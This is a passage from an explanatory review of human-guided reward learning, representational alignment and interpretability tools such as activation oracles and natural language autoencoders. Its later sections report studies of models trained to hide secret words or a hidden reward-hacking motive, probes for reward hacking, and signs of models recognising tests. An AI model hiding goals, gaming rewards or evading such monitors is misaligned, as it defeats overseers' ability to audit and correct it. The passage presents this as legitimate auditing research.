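R(τ) = θ₁Φ₁(τ) + θ₂Φ₂(τ) + … + θₖΦₖ(τ),

where the weight θᵢ is positive if the person wants more of the feature and negative if they want less. Estimating the weights from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward and looks for the behaviour.

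People don't always choose the best path, so the usual model assumes only that they choose better ones more often:

P(τ | θ) ∝ exp(βR(τ)).

If there are two paths, with rewards 2 and 1, a person with β = 1 takes the better one 73 percent of the time. With β = 3 the figure is 95 percent, and with β = 0 the person chooses at random.

After a push, the robot compares the corrected path τ_H with the path τ it had planned, and changes each weight by α[Φᵢ(τ_H) − Φᵢ(τ)]. Suppose the push raises the total for laptop distance by 3 and lowers the total for height by 1. With α = 0.1, the weight on distance rises by 0.3 and the weight on height falls by 0.1. The change in height may be accidental, since an arm can easily drop a little while someone pushes it sideways. Bobu and colleagues therefore update only the feature that changed most, citing earlier evidence that people find it easier to correct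 one feature at a time.

### One path, two explanations

Sometimes no feature clearly stands out. Suppose the robot considers two explanations for a corrected path, "avoid the laptop" and "stay low", and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. The path has a likelihood of 0.6 if the person wanted to avoid the laptop and 0.5 if they wanted the arm to stay low. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "avoid the laptop" becomes

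0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 0.55.

The person then says "mind the computer", which has a likelihood of 0.9 under the first explanation and 0.1 under the second. If the hint and the push are independent given the explanation, the probability rises to

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.92.

Without the hint, the robot would need about thirteen equally ambiguous pushes to become this confident. A push in a different scene, where avoiding the laptop meant lifting the arm, could make it this confident much faster.

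### What a demonstrator forgot to show

The model above has a single β, so it assumes that people attend equally to every feature. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu) gives each feature its own βᵢ, so that the probability of a path depends on the sum of βᵢθᵢΦᵢ(τ). Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the demonstrations, so a person who doesn't care about the laptop (θᵢ = 0) behaves just like one who cares but is too busy keeping the cup upright to attend to it (βᵢ = 0).

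The robot looks for features that vary a lot across demonstrations, which suggests that the person was not controlling them. It then names one of these features in a sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests more demonstrations. When learning, it gives the named feature a high β in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. When the robot explained its request for demonstrations in a sentence, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards among the test paths. It fell by 0.018 when the robot requested demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed its current behaviour. Much of the sentence's advantage came from the adjusted values of β. When the researchers applied the same adjustment in all three conditions,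 the differences were no longer significant. The sentence always named the right feature, so this experiment did not test whether the robot could find it. Participants did not report less effort with the sentence. Five preferred watching the robot and five preferred being told.

### Demonstrations read through named conditions

A robot can also resolve an ambiguity by trying out the possible interpretations. In *Learning from Ambiguous Demonstrations with Self-Explanation Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Zha, Guan and Kambhampati, 2024), a simulated arm has to push a block into a yellow region and a ring into a blue one. The two regions swap colours between episodes. If a demonstration ends with the block in region 2 while that region is yellow, the person may have meant "block to yellow" or "block to region 2".

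The system, SERLfD, begins with a list of ten yes-or-no conditions, such as "block at yellow" and "block at region 2". A classifier for each condition returns pᵢ = 1 if the condition holds and −1 otherwise. A neural network gives each condition a weight uᵢ that depends on the state, and the system computes h(s) = Σᵢ uᵢpᵢ(s). It trains the weights to separate successful attempts from failed ones. Pushing the block into region 2 fails whenever that region is blue, and these failures are evidence against interpreting region 2 as the goal.

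The sum h then acts as the potential in reward shaping, adding h(s′) − h(s) to each step's reward. Suppose "block at yellow" has weight 0.7, each "block at region" condition has 0.1, "block at blue" has 0, and the weights stay fixed during the step. Moving the block into region 1 while that region is yellow changes two conditions from −1 to 1 and adds 2 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.6. Moving it into region 2 while that region is blue adds 0.2. The learner also receives the conditions and their weights as extra inputs.

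Demonstrators steered the robot arm with a keyboard and recorded 8 to 16 demonstrations for each of three tasks. A Pac-Man game had five demonstrations. Over three runs per setting, agents with SERLfD mostly learned more steadily and reached higher scores sooner than the same learners with demonstrations alone. On the easiest pushing task, SERLfD made little difference for one of the two learners. The extra inputs helped more than the extra reward.

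The trained networks usually gave more weight to colours than to region numbers, as the demonstrators intended. But once the block was in place, only one region was free, so "ring at blue" and "ring at region 1" described the same placement. One agent then favoured the region number. This did no harm in the task, but a person reading the weights would get the wrong reason for the placement, much as with a reasoning shortcut. All the tests were in simulation, and Zha and colleagues name their reliance on very good object trackers as a limitation. The method also assumes that what the demonstrator had in mind is on the list. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that systems of this kind should always keep some uncertainty about what they have inferred, in case the list is missing what the demonstrator meant.

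### Pointing at what matters

A trainer can judge an agent's actions and point out which objects mattered. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents EXPAND, a system that uses both kinds of feedback. Every few episodes, the trainer watches a recent attempt, marks actions as good or bad and selects the relevant objects. An object detector draws a box around each object and a tracker follows it from frame to frame, so in a driving game the trainer only has to deselect the irrelevant cars. EXPAND then makes copies of each frame with everything outside the chosen boxes blurred to varying degrees.

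The learner is a Q-network, and the feedback enters its training through two losses.

- The first concerns the trainer's judgements. For an action marked good, the loss is the gap between the highest Q-value in that state and the Q-value of the marked action. For an action marked bad, training pushes its Q-value at least a fixed margin below that of the best alternative. The loss applies to the original frame and to the blurred copies.
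- The second penalises any difference between the Q-values for a frame and for its blurred copies. If toggling at the door has a value of 0.50 in the original and 0.42 after the far wall is blurred, training reduces the gap of 0.08.

In the main experiments, which used five tasks, trained agents judged the actions and handwritten code selected the objects. In a taxi game and in Pong, EXPAND learned to play almost perfectly with 35 percent less experience than learners that received only good-or-bad judgements. In the driving game Enduro, it passed a score of 60 after 80,000 steps, compared with 120,000 for an established method. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than the same learner without the marked objects. Blurring whole frames or cropping them at random did not help and lowered scores on some tasks, so the benefit came from knowing which parts of the frame to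 leave sharp.

The researchers also tested each method on Enduro with human trainers, in three runs of at most 30 minutes each. Trainers gave an average of 2,405 judgements when they did not select objects and 2,026 when they did, about 16 percent fewer. The agents trained with object selection still played clearly better.

### Advice turned into imagined examples

In *Bridging the Gap*, Yeh, Gervasio and colleagues (2018) convert a person's advice into imagined training examples for a deep reinforcement learning agent. A patent, *Synthetic training examples from advice for training autonomous agents* (2023), describes a very similar system in Minecraft. The agent stands on a small island surrounded by lava and must break a cobblestone block with a pickaxe, then touch a blue column.

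The person gives advice by filling in a template. For "Avoid Contact (lava)", the system places the character next to lava in a separate, empty world, walks it into the lava and records a reward of −100. For "Approach (column)", it walks the character to the column from different starting points and records +100. A Q-network normally learns by replaying stored steps, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and a reward. These imagined steps have the same form, so the network can replay them alongside real ones.

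The agent observes 98 blocks around it, and any of them might seem to explain the reward in an imagined example. If a mushroom stood near the lava, the agent could learn to avoid mushrooms. The system therefore sets every block except the lava to zero, which has roughly the same effect as EXPAND's blurring. No template covered breaking the cobblestone, so the agent had to learn that from its own attempts and combine it with the advice. Yeh and colleagues report faster learning and higher success rates. Someone has to write the templates and a simple model of what each action does.

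### Teaching the features themselves

The features or objects so far came from a list or a detector, but people can also teach a robot a new feature directly, using what *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) calls feature traces. To teach "close to the laptop", a person holds the robot's arm above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it steadily away. The person only has to keep the feature decreasing, so the method doesn't need numerical ratings of closeness, which people give unreliably.

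Every earlier state in a trace should have a higher feature value than every later one, so a single trace of 20 states gives 190 ordered pairs. Bobu and colleagues train a neural network φ on these pairs with

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′)).

The network is also trained to give all the starting states the same value, and likewise all the end states. Ten traces of 20 states each give 1,900 ordered pairs and 90 pairs with equal values. The person giving the traces should start from different heights and move in different directions, or the network may learn "to the left of the laptop" instead of the intended feature.

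A trace teaches the robot how to measure closeness, but not whether closeness is good. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls traces a purely supplementary form of feedback because the robot must still learn the weights from demonstrations or corrections. It needs fewer of these once it has the features. In most of Bobu and colleagues' tests, the resulting rewards carried over to new situations better than rewards learned directly from raw states. The advantage was less clear in their user study, where novices taught the features in a simulator because the pandemic had forced the study online.

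Some features are hard to demonstrate in isolation, and people may not be able to name them. In 2023, Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed asking similarity questions in such cases. The robot shows a person three paths, and the person picks the two that are most alike. Training then moves the vectors representing those two paths closer together and the vector for the third further away. Two paths that look different but both keep a cup upright and away from a laptop should end up with similar vectors. Bobu's group found that the resulting representations generalised better than ones learned without human input or from task feedback alone, but described them as far from perfect. The dimensions of such a representation have no names, so a person cannot refer to them in later advice.

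### Letting language choose the features

Language can narrow down the features before the robot learns from demonstrations. In 2024, Andi Peng and colleagues had a language model read a description of the task and remove irrelevant parts of the scene from the robot's input. Later that year, they had a language model propose features that would explain how a demonstration differed from the robot's ordinary behaviour.

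Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, combine the two ideas. Their robot carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and describes the scene with 19 numbers. Given "stay away from the laptop", a language model marks each number as relevant (mⱼ = 1) or irrelevant (mⱼ = 0). Training then changes the irrelevant numbers at random and penalises any effect on the learned reward r:

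Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|.

Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero worked well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's masks, because a number removed by mistake could not be recovered. With the penalty, the demonstrations can partly outweigh such a mistake.

In simulation, the researchers gave each of five features a positive, negative or zero weight, which allows 3⁵ − 1 = 242 different preferences. A reward model that received the instruction without a mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well as one with a mask.

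When people say only "stay away", a second language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and suggests what the person meant. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4 percent of the time. The table shows how this affected the masks. Precision is the share of numbers marked relevant that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant numbers that the model marked.

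| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Clarified with the demonstration | 0.705 | 0.882 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 |

Clarification removed many irrelevant numbers but also a few relevant ones. On a real robot arm, choosing paths with the language model's masks reduced the shortfall from the best path by 44.8 percent compared with using no masks. Two experts gave all 1,200 demonstrations for that test, so it is unclear how well the method works for ordinary users.

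### Measuring whether a network and a person see alike

These methods are all meant to bring the learner's representation closer to the person's. Researchers call this closeness representational alignment, and they can measure it without naming any features. They compare which things the person and the learner each treat as similar, so it doesn't matter that the neurons have no fixed order.

| Pair | Person's ranking | Network's similarity score |
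|---|---|---|
| Yellow key and blue key | 1 | 1.0 |
| Yellow key and yellow door | 2 | 2.0 |
| Blue key and yellow door | 3 | 0.0 |

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, correlates the two sets of similarities over all pairs. In this invented example, the network swaps the first two ranks, which gives a rank correlation of 0.5. Centred kernel alignment, another common measure, uses the sizes of the similarities as well as their order, so the choice of measure can change which network counts as more human-like.

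In the odd-one-out test, people see three pictures and choose the one that doesn't belong. A network pairs two of the items and leaves out the third, and the probability of each pairing is proportional to e raised to the two items' similarity score. Here the network pairs the yellow key with the yellow door and leaves out the blue key with probability e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.67, whereas most people would leave out the door.

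These differences matter in few-shot learning, where someone teaches a concept with only a few examples. If a person labels the yellow key "key", this network will extend the word to the yellow door sooner than to the blue key.

In 2023, Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths predicted mathematically that the relationship between alignment and few-shot learning is U-shaped, with the worst learning at middling levels of alignment. Yes-or-no answers give some intuition for this. If two parties agree on 90 percent of questions, each answer carries about 0.53 bits of information. It carries just as much if they agree on only 10 percent, because the listener can learn to reverse the answers, but it carries nothing if they agree on 50 percent. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found the predicted shape among 491 vision models, and the most aligned models also performed better on unusual images. They concluded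 that alignment is often sufficient for good few-shot learning but not necessary. But the models differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that alignment caused the better results.

Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) trained vision models to match human similarity judgements more closely. Their earlier work had found that larger networks matched these judgements hardly any better than smaller ones. Networks tended to miss the broad groupings that people use, such as animals versus tools, even when they separated similar breeds of dog well. The researchers first fitted a teacher model to a large collection of human odd-one-out choices. They used it to predict the odd one out in many more sets of three images, then trained other pretrained vision models to reproduce its predictions, including their uncertainty. The resulting models matched human judgements better at several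 levels of detail, and did better at few-shot learning and on images unlike their training data. Most of the training signal came from the teacher, so any mistakes it made in extending human judgements to new images would have carried over to the other models.

### Whether agreeing with people costs performance

One objection is that a network might do better with features people don't use, and some evidence supports it. In 2022, Thomas Fel and colleagues compared 84 image classifiers and found that the more accurate ones relied on parts of the image that matched people's choices less well. Muttenthaler and colleagues reported in 2023 that simply fitting a network's representation to human similarity judgements damaged its finer distinctions and made it worse at other tasks. When Guan and colleagues trained a game-playing agent to make its attention map match the regions people had marked,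 it failed to learn a usable policy on any of the five tasks.

In each case, using the same kind of human data differently gave better results. Fel's group trained classifiers to match human strategies while learning to classify images, which improved both their agreement with humans and their accuracy. Muttenthaler's group changed the network's broad groupings but kept its fine distinctions, which raised few-shot accuracy. EXPAND used the marked regions only to teach the agent what it could ignore, and let it learn how to use the rest. Any harm from using human data therefore seems to depend on how much of the network's own structure the training overwrites.

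The image benchmarks somewhat favour agreement, because people also defined the categories that the networks have to recognise. They are weaker evidence about tasks such as finding a new game strategy, where the most useful features may be ones no person has noticed.

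## Translating a network's activations into text and back

Similarity measures show whether a network groups things as people do, but not what any one activation contains. Suppose a language model is playing a text version of the key-and-door task and walks away from the door. It may have represented the door as locked, or the key as the wrong colour, or neither. To find out, someone has to translate the activation into terms people understand. If the translation also worked in reverse, a person could change the activation by editing the text.

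### Readouts with a fixed vocabulary

The simplest translator is a linear probe, the same kind of classifier that yields a concept activation vector. It gives the probability that a concept applies, such as "the door is locked". For an activation of 4,000 numbers this takes about 4,000 multiplications, so a probe can check every token while a model runs. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) presents probes that detect in real time when a model is earning its reward by cheating.

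A probe finds only the concept that somebody trained it to find. Sparse autoencoders need no labels. They learn a long dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and approximate each activation as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

with a penalty that keeps most of the strengths fᵢ at zero. Someone then has to name each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the training objective rewards only accurate reconstruction, so unreadable directions would satisfy it just as well. A name can also be wrong without anyone noticing. A direction labelled "key" might respond to any small yellow object, and the label would seem right until a yellow ball appeared.

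Lenses avoid the naming step by mapping an intermediate activation to the model's own vocabulary and listing the highest-scoring words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a recent example, the J++ lens, which uses a single linear map for each layer. It reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than its predecessors, mainly because it discards groups of activations with noisy readings.

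All of these tools score items separately. "Key", "door" and "yellow" may all score highly whether the key is yellow or the door is, and only a sentence can state which. Investigators also often begin with only a vague idea of what has gone wrong, so they don't know which probe to train.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced the design in 2024, and Adam Karvonen and colleagues broadened its training and named it in 2025. The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study, the target model. Training changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights.

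Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, explain how the activations get into the oracle. The target model processes a prompt, and the researchers record its activations h₁, …, h₁₀ at one layer for the last ten tokens. The oracle's own prompt contains ten placeholder tokens and a question such as "Does the model expect the door to open?" At an early layer, the oracle has its own activation rₖ for each placeholder, and the researchers change it to

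r̃ₖ = rₖ + s‖rₖ‖ · hₖ/‖hₖ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and s is usually 1. If rₖ has length 5 and hₖ has length 80, this adds a vector of length 5 that points in the direction of hₖ. Karvonen's group added the vector instead of overwriting rₖ because overwriting made the lengths at these positions grow about 100,000-fold during training.

The oracle learns from about a million examples, each pairing recorded activations with a desired answer. In some examples the answer is about the instructions a developer gave the target model. In others it is a yes or no, or the words just before or after the recorded tokens.

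An oracle can easily look better than it is if it guesses the surrounding text from an activation and answers from that guess, as anyone who had read the text could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) calls this text inversion and introduces AObench, a set of eleven tests designed to limit its influence. In one test, the oracle receives activations for identical tokens from different contexts, to check whether its answers differ. In others, it has to say whether the target model is about to abandon its line of reasoning, or which numbers are in an equation.

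Bauer and colleagues also changed how oracles learn. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing the old questions with these raised the AObench score from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is guessing. The score reached 0.435 when they also used activations from five layers instead of one, trained the oracle on text the target model had written itself, and increased s.

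The new questions at first made false details more common, because the oracle now made specific claims. The score for avoiding false details then rose from 68.8 to 84.6 percent as the researchers added the other changes. Bauer and colleagues describe the improved oracle as marginally more capable and substantially easier to use. Oracles they trained for a single narrow task matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

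The number of activations an oracle receives also matters. When asked to explain why a model was about to change its mind, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last token's activation and 2.10 with the activations of the last fifty tokens. With about twenty tokens, it did as well as the model itself did when asked with the full text in view, and with fifty it did better.

### Whether an oracle's confidence means anything

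Torrielli and colleagues tested whether users can tell an oracle's good answers from its bad ones. They used models trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it, so a correct answer had to come from the activations. With 20 words, 100 prompts and three ways of asking, each oracle got 6,000 questions, and guessing would be right one time in twenty.

The researchers compared several ways to measure confidence. One was to ask the oracle for a number from 0 to 100. Another was to sample twenty answers and use the share that agreed, so 14 answers of "moon" would give a confidence of 0.7. A third, forced choice, was to score all twenty candidate words directly and use the highest-scoring word's share of the probability.

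The last three columns of the table show the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 means the confidence is useless.

| Oracle | Correct, free answer | Correct, forced choice | Stated number | Agreement of twenty | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
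| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The stated number did not help separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" nearly every time, and Qwen3.6-27B gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. Agreement among samples worked much better. Bauer and colleagues had found the same on their own secret-word test. Keeping only answers shared by at least eight of ten samples raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 percent, but left only 19.4 percent of the questions.

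Forced choice helped because most of the oracle's wrong free-text answers were outside the list of candidate words. They were words like "secret" or "password", often copied from the question. When the oracle had to choose from the list, it found the right word in a third to a half of these cases, so it had picked up more from the activations than its free answers conveyed. But free text was meant for auditors looking for an unknown hidden goal, and they have no such list.

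### An oracle that learns not to report a word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model it will inspect can make it less accurate. They trained models to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained an oracle on each model's activations. For models that gave hints freely and had been trained only on this game, an oracle trained on the original, unmodified model named the hidden word 94 percent of the time. Oracles trained on a model hiding a different word named it 71 percent of the time, and oracles trained on a model hiding the same word only 35 percent.

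The loss affected specific words. On models that hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. Linear probes on the oracle's late layers identified the word far more often than chance, so the information was still inside the oracle. Removing the changes that training had made to layers 18 to 23 partly restored the word's probability. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that training had altered how the oracle gets from the stored concept to the answer.

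The experiments don't establish the exact cause. The oracle may learn to ignore a word that is present in every training activation because the word never helps to distinguish one right answer from another. They covered one model family and five words, and differences were smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about their secret. Even so, an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

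### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles require a question, and training them requires examples with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs neither. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input into a code and then reproduce the input from that code. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is an English passage of up to about 500 tokens.

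An NLA has two parts, both made from the target model. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation z. The reconstructor reads z without seeing h. It consists of the target model's layers up to the one that produced h, followed by a learned linear map, and outputs an estimate ĥ. Training minimises the average squared distance

L = E‖h − ĥ‖²,

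after scaling every h to length 1. For the model at the door, z might be "holding a blue key, facing a locked yellow door, expects it to open". If the reconstructor gets close to h from these words, they contain much of what sets h apart from other activations.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average leaves an error of 0.50 and the NLA leaves 0.15, the FVE is 0.70.

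A plain copy of the target model writes nonsense when given one of its own later activations in place of a word, because it has never processed such an input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave the verbaliser and reconstructor a warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and prompted Claude Opus 4.5 to write a short analysis of each, imagining what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. They then trained the verbaliser to produce the analysis from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the analysis. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. The explanations inherit their style, and possibly some assumptions, from Claude's guesses about what happens inside language models.

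*Reinforcement learning.* After the warm start, the two parts train together on new activations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, moving ĥ closer to h. The error can't pass back through a choice of words, so the verbaliser instead receives a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖² for each explanation. The version for open models uses GRPO, so if four explanations of the same activation leave errors of 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30, the one with 0.10 becomes more likely and the one with 0.30 less likely.

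This reward does not require readable English. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while the FVE went up. The researchers therefore also penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from its warm-start writing. With the warm start and this penalty, the FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8, and each doubling of the number of training steps added about the same amount.

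### What the explanations contain

A high FVE shows that two vectors are close, but not that the sentences are true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a parallel method by Chalnev, whose explanations could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. But linear probes classified the same activations better than the explanations did.

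Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested the explanations on five tasks where they knew something the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes one of these tasks, in which a model's prompt contains about thirty multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The square always marks a right answer or always marks a wrong one, and the explanation should state which.

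Scores generally rose during training for NLAs built on three Claude models, Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but some gains were small, such as the Opus NLA's rise from 83 to 86 percent on the classification task. This may be because the missing information isn't in the activation, because it is hard to put into words, or because the test is noisy. A language model that could read the whole input would probably do well on all five tasks, so the tasks are useful for comparing NLAs but don't show that an NLA finds anything a reader of the input would miss.

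Bazzani and Mossing tested harder cases by asking Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model answered more accurately from NLA explanations of a few of its own activations than from the text itself. Its activations evidently contained information that it couldn't report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so whether information counts as hidden depends on the model.

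The verbaliser and reconstructor might have developed a private code, for example by using sentence order to carry information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting explanations before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the gap did not widen over training. Shortening them to a few sentences or removing contradictions lowered it a lot, but these changes also remove content. The researchers conclude there is little evidence of a code, though they expect one could develop with enough training.

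*Confabulation.* The explanations contain many false statements about the text the model was reading, and the rate stayed about the same throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims and judge them. In explanations for a text about Korean history, general themes such as "Joseon dynasty historical records" were right more often than the names of people, and names were right more often than supposed quotations. Most false claims were related to the text. One explanation mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle of the right dynasty that the passage didn't mention.

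True claims recur more often than false ones in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect is too noisy to settle individual cases, so the researchers read explanations for repeated themes. These findings concern only claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. Nobody has a similar record of what the model was "thinking", so the error rate for claims about that is unknown.

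### More training and better input

More training does not reliably make an NLA more useful. Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps and found large gains on all their tests in the first 100. After that, the explanations kept getting better at revealing secret words but got worse at identifying a book's period or the method behind a mental calculation, even though reconstruction still improved. They suggest that the verbaliser replaces facts that matter to an auditor with others that help more in reconstructing the vector. Repeating the input word for word would also give a good reconstruction, and explanations sometimes quote from it.

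Their improved version reads 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions, because some information never reaches the single layer that an ordinary NLA reads. For the last 50 training steps, a judge also rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones. This made the explanations substantially more accurate. When the researchers used the judge throughout training, the explanations became vague, because vague statements are rarely false.

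None of this changed the results of one test much. Qwen3-8B saw 30 questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. If it chose that option, the task was to tell from the explanation whether the mark had caused the mistake. The researchers could check this by removing the mark and asking again. Activations may contain little about what a model would have done in other circumstances, which is often what an investigator most wants to know.

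An NLA can also describe the difference between two activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's original activations from those it produced after learning to hide a word. The NLA's descriptions of the differences revealed the word for most of the models they tested. Training the NLA further on differences made it better at revealing the word for models that were not in its training data.

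### From an odd reply to faulty training data

NLA explanations have been most convincing where researchers could check them by other means. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to messages written entirely in English. In one case, the NLA explanations referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. When researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

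Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted mentions of languages in the explanations for five such conversations. Mentions of the language the model eventually replied in appeared early and persisted, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed to represent the user as a foreigner writing in English. It could have learned this from training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

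A person using a probe would have had to suspect the user's supposed nationality beforehand. The explanations suggested it unprompted, and the data then provided evidence independent of the NLA.

Another case shows why it matters which token an explanation describes. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Explanations indicated that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate analysis of its features supported this. Some explanations mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers infer from this that the model registered the mismatch at that point and had not planned to deceive.

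They also used an NLA to look for signs that a model represents its situation as a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports such signs in 26 percent of problems from a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. The signs became more common when the researchers steered the model toward the idea of being tested, and generally less common when they made the test look more realistic. A conversation counted if even one of fifty randomly chosen tokens had a matching explanation, so the percentages are useful for comparing situations but don't measure how strongly the model "believes" it is being tested.

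The hardest trial was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to behave oddly, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. All its oddities came from one hidden motive, to exploit the supposed biases of reward models. An AI agent had to discover this motive without access to the training data. It succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3 percent with other tools. The text from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive behind them.

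### Changing activations by editing the text

The reconstructor turns text into activations, so people can use it to write to a network as well as read from it. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a network's activations. They usually obtain it by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt, such as one that mentions a test and one that doesn't. With an NLA, they can obtain it by editing an explanation instead.

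Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyme. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it normally ended the second with "rabbit". At the line break, before the second line began, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house" throughout the explanation. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference,

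Δ = AR(z_edited) − AR(z_original),

where AR is the reconstructor. Then they changed the model's activation at the line break to

h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. With α = 0.2, for example, the added vector is a fifth as long as h. Using the difference matters because an NLA loses part of every activation. Whatever the reconstructor gets wrong in both versions cancels out, and the rest of h stays as it was.

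When the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, the rhyme in Opus 4.6 did not change. The same replacement worked consistently in Haiku 3.5, where earlier research had shown which layer held the plan.

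The edited text contained the word "mouse", so steering might merely have made that word more likely. In a second experiment that avoided this problem, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a line of code that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of the code's last token and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did with a random vector of the same kind, although the edit had not introduced any number.

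Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld suggest that the vector may carry the content of the edit into the model much as a new sentence in the prompt would. If so, the experiment shows that the activation affects the choice, but not that it is a belief. The set-up was also fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered how often the model chose even numbers, and the effect did not appear on Anthropic's public service.

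Someone could try the same with the key-and-door task by changing "any key opens the door" to "only the yellow key opens the door". Unlike correcting a concept bottleneck, this would not require a unit reserved for the concept, but it would also lack the bottleneck's guarantee that later layers use the corrected value. The published edits changed a rhyme and the sign of a reward, so they don't show whether a network would apply a new rule consistently over many steps.

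### Who can use these tools

Reading an NLA's output well takes practice, even though sentences are easier to read than vectors. A user has to choose the layer and the tokens, discount details that appear only once and confirm the rest by other means. In *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) ask how people other than researchers could work with a network's internal state. They call this neural representation interaction and describe each interface by four choices. The last column shows how they classify TalkTuner, which displays what a chatbot has inferred about its user's age, gender and similar traits, and lets the user change it.

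| Choice | Options | TalkTuner |
|---|---|---|
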